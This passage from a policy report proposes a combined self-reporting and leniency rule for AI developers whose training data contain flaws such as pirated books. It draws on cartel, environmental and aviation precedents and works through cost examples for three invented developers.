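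A raid on one cartel also prompted confessions about others. Among cartels that shared members, 78 of 176 leniency applications came within six months of a raid on a different cartel with a member in common. Raids did not raise the confession rate in the cartels they targeted. If training data worked the same way, inspecting one developer might prompt others that had bought data from the same supplier to report flaws.

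Making the reward certain also helps. Until the Commission made immunity automatic in 2002, it had received an application before starting its investigation in only 24% of the cartels it detected. That share nearly tripled afterwards. Using a statistical model that controls for economic conditions and each company's record, Zhou finds that the new rules increased early applications but not later ones. The sample contains only cartels the Commission caught, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent.

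American prosecutors make the same distinction. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, a company that reports a cartel after an investigation has begun gets leniency only if the department decides, in its "sole discretion", that it lacks the evidence to convict. Immunity for the company's employees is also discretionary.

Most regimes also require any needed repair, and they usually exclude deliberate or serious wrongdoing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies these conditions to AI companies. It describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

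### Where the cases conflict

Unlike the environmental and aviation regimes, cartel leniency forgives a deliberate crime. The department's manual excludes only companies that coerced others or clearly led or started the cartel. This makes sense for a cartel, because sparing one member lets prosecutors convict the rest. If a lone developer confesses to piracy, there is usually nobody else to convict, so full forgiveness would leave the violation unpunished.

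The regimes also differ on secrecy. NASA removes pilots' names, whereas EPA publishes its settlements. Secrecy encourages candour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and predicts the same for AI. But if developers' names are kept secret, authors can't claim payment from them.

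A polluter loses its discount if an outsider finds the violation first, but a pilot can still qualify for the waiver. The pilots' rule would suit AI developers whose training data anyone can search.

The hardest disagreement is over compensation. Lapenta describes a proposal from some economists to exempt the first cartel member to confess from all damages claims and make the other members pay its share. Britain's competition regulator has raised a similar idea. JD Supra's *No Blankets Allowed* reports that a European Commission official rejected the idea in early 2026, arguing that a bigger reward for the first confessor could discourage later ones whose evidence the Commission also needs. That objection hardly applies to a lone developer, but then nobody else would be liable for its share.

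A fund could pay instead. Lapenta points to the US securities regulator, which can put the fines it collects into a fund for harmed investors. One study found that these funds paid out about as much as the average class action.

### The combined rule

The rule below is original to this report. Most of its parts have a precedent in the cases, but no country has tried them together.

The amounts extend the running example. A flaw carries a penalty of 100, or 500 if the developer knew about it. Outsiders have a 0.60 probability of finding it in open data and 0.05 in closed data. Repair costs 10. The flaw causes 60 in harm, so 60 of the ordinary penalty compensates victims and the other 40 is punishment.

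1. Each developer publishes its training data or deposits a complete register with a neutral body. The register lists every item and its source, and owners can search it for their own works. Naming a public dataset counts as publishing that part of the data.
2. A developer that does neither pays a fixed penalty for non-disclosure of 55, whether or not its data contain a flaw. If an owner sues, the court presumes that the developer used the work without a lawful copy unless it proves otherwise.
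3. A developer that finds, reports and repairs a flaw pays at most 25, and knowing about the flaw doesn't increase the sum. If it gained more than 25 from the flaw, it repays the gain instead. If it repairs the flaw before anyone suffers harm, it pays only for the repair.
4. If an outsider finds a flaw in disclosed data and the developer then repairs it promptly, the developer pays the 60 of harm but no punishment.
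5. A developer that broke the law deliberately can't use the limits in points 3 and 4. If it confesses before anyone finds out and before a regulator announces an inspection of its data, it pays 100, or its gain if that is larger. If it confesses later or someone catches it, it pays 500.
6. Reports go to the neutral body, which can't fine anyone, and no court or regulator may use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. A separate regulator inspects the data of developers chosen at random.
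7. Victims of a reported flaw receive the full 60. A fund pays whatever the developer doesn't, using penalties for non-disclosure and the punitive part of other penalties.

The charge of 55 comes from the earlier example, where that amount would make a developer publish a flaw it knew about. The register is for companies that would rather not show competitors their data. The limits have to bind private claimants as well as regulators, so Congress would have to enact them in the United States.

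### Three invented developers

The first is a non-profit that published an open dataset. Its software had collected copied books from a website that looked legitimate. Under present law it expects to pay 0.60 × 100, or 60. Under the rule it can report the flaw and pay 25 plus 10 for the repair, or 35. If it instead waits to see whether an outsider finds the books, it expects to pay 0.60 × (60 + 10), or 42.

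The second is a small laboratory that named a public dataset in a research paper without checking that the dataset's books were lawful. It also expects to pay 60 today, but would expect to pay only 5 if it had written "web data" instead. It saved 30 by not buying the books, so under the rule it pays that 30 plus 10 for the repair. The total of 40 is slightly less than the 42 it would expect to pay by waiting. If it had hidden the dataset's name, it would owe the 55 for non-disclosure and expect to lose another 60 to owners relying on the presumption.

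The third is a large company that knowingly downloaded a pirate library and keeps its data closed. It now expects to pay 0.05 × 500, or 25. Under the rule it has three choices:

- It can confess, for 100 plus 10 for the repair.
- It can refuse to disclose, for 55 plus an expected 80 in claims. The 80 assumes that owners win the ordinary 100 in 55% of cases and that proof of the piracy raises the penalty to 500 in another 5%.
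- It can deposit a false register that omits the library. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 0.30, this costs 0.30 × 500, or 150.

| Developer | Expected cost now | Cost of reporting under the rule | Next cheapest choice under the rule | Victims receive now, on average | Victims receive after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit with an open dataset | 60 | 35 | 42 (wait) | 60 | 60 |
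| Small laboratory that named a public dataset | 60 | 40 | 42 (wait) | 60 | 60 |
| Large company with a pirate library | 25 | 110 | 135 (refuse to disclose) | 25 | 60 |

Under present law, the non-profit expects to pay more than twice as much as the company. Under the rule, the company pays about three times as much as the non-profit, and reporting is the cheapest choice for each developer.

This result depends heavily on inspections. Without them, a false register would cost the company only 25 on average, so it would lie. Confessing costs 110, which is cheaper than lying only if the chance of detection is above 22%. A regulator could instead raise the penalty for a false register, but at a 5% chance of detection, the total a company pays if caught would have to exceed 2,200.

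The fund could also run short. Victims of the non-profit and the laboratory need 65 from it, and the company's confession adds only 40. A single penalty for non-disclosure would cover the difference, but if the rule worked well, few developers would owe one. Governments might then have to charge all developers a levy.

Point 4 makes searching less attractive. A non-profit that doesn't know whether its data contain a flaw expects to pay 0.3 × 42, or 12.6, if it never looks. If it searches before training and repairs what it finds, it expects to pay 3, so the search is worth 9.6 to the non-profit, compared with 15 to society. Without point 4 the two values would match, but a developer in LAION's position would owe the full penalty whenever an outsider searched faster.

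### Where the rule could fail

Developers might report trivial flaws and hide serious ones, as polluters appear to have done. Cartel enforcement partly addresses this problem with a marker, which holds an applicant's place in line for leniency. To get one, a company must identify itself and its industry and describe the conduct it has found. It must later supply enough information to earn conditional leniency. A developer could likewise hold a place with a short notice, but would lose it unless it supplied the source of each item and proof of repair. Under this rule, Amazon's million unusable reports would have lapsed.

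The marker does not stop developers from filing honest reports of small flaws to keep inspectors away. EPA seems to have inspected companies less after they reported, so inspectors should choose which developers to inspect without looking at their reports.

Recovering the developer's gain is harder. In the example, a developer with open data does better to wait if its flaw saved it more than 32. Cartel leniency mostly leaves customers to recover the gain through lawsuits, and doing the same here would defeat the purpose of the limit. None of the cases shows how to recover a large gain without discouraging the report.

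Only published data or a searchable register counts as disclosure under the rule, so vague summaries fail. The EU's template suggests using a standard format. Without one, disclosures may end up like California's privacy notices, which a source cited by Shen and colleagues describes as "functionally useless".

Developers could still evade a searchable register. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, so the rule would need to define a match, and researchers have yet to settle on a definition. The register could also omit an entire source. US law lets competitors sue over misleading labels, as Shen and colleagues note, and the juice maker POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over claims about pomegranate. But competitors can't test a closed dataset the way they can test a bottle of juice, so only inspections or former employees are likely to reveal the omission.

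A company could also pirate books deliberately, profit from them for years and confess just before an inspection. Under the environmental policy, a company gets no discount once discovery is imminent, and under point 5 it gets none once a regulator has announced an inspection. The US leniency policy also requires a company to report promptly after discovering the violation. A company that pirates deliberately knows about the violation from the first day, so under a strict deadline it would soon have no reason to confess.

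The rule could charge more for each year of delay, but the company in the example would refuse to disclose if confessing cost more than 125 before repairs. Lapenta describes a related danger in cartel cases, where generous settlements encourage companies to wait until the authority has built its case. The discount for a late confession should therefore always be smaller than the discount for an early one.

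Repaying the gain would stop such a company from profiting, but only if the gain could be calculated. EPA could estimate what GTE saved by not filing forms, but the cases contain no method for valuing the improvement that a pirate library makes to a model.

The neutral body might grow too close to the developers it serves. The aviation case suggests keeping it separate from the agency that imposes penalties and barring its analysts from industry jobs while they work there. These safeguards are easier to apply to pilots' reports than to training data, because government agencies have few AI experts, as Shen and colleagues point out, and the companies employ many. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government database that would give companies useful analysis in return for their reports. This might encourage reporting, but it would also bring the body closer to the developers.

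The presumption of use limits the damage, since an author can go to court without the neutral body's agreement. The presumption does not help people harmed by poisoned data or by a careless inspector. No case shows how to keep an overseer independent when it oversees only a handful of companies.

Different national laws could undo the rule. Lapenta writes that the bank UBS won immunity from a €2.5 billion European fine for its part in a cartel over yen interest-rate derivatives, but the US Justice Department prosecuted it for wire fraud. UBS also paid fines to two other regulators. In Latin America, leniency applications and information shared among four countries led to several investigations of the same cartel.

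Suppose the large company confesses in one country, and another country without the rule can impose an ordinary penalty of 100. If the confession raises the chance of detection there from 0.05 to 0.60, it adds 55 to the company's expected cost. Confessing then costs 165 in total, which is more than refusing to disclose.

Patent law suggests part of an answer, because one international application secures an inventor's priority in every participating country. The EU has a similar arrangement for cartels, in which a company that applies to the Commission for leniency can also file a summary with national authorities to keep its place in line if the Commission drops the case. These systems establish who came first, but they don't make one country accept another's limit on damages. A limit enacted by Congress would not bind a French court hearing a French author's claim, and none of the cases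 suggests a way to change that without a treaty.

Developers can't recreate records they never kept for models they have already trained. EPA gives the new owner of a polluting site a fresh period to report old violations, and the rule could give developers a similar period starting on the day it takes effect. They could then report old flaws on the same terms as new ones, and the presumption of use would apply only to models trained after that date.

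The second difficulty is the cost of repair. If the non-profit had to spend 80 on retraining a model, reporting the flaw would cost it 105, while ignoring it would cost 60 on average. For copied books, the rule could accept a cheaper repair, in which the developer deletes the books from its data and leaves them out of its next model, and the authors receive their compensation.

Compensation does not make a model trained on abuse images acceptable, and the techniques that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in 2024 could not reliably remove data from a trained model. A regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model, but a developer that expected such an order would have a strong reason never to search its training data for abuse images.
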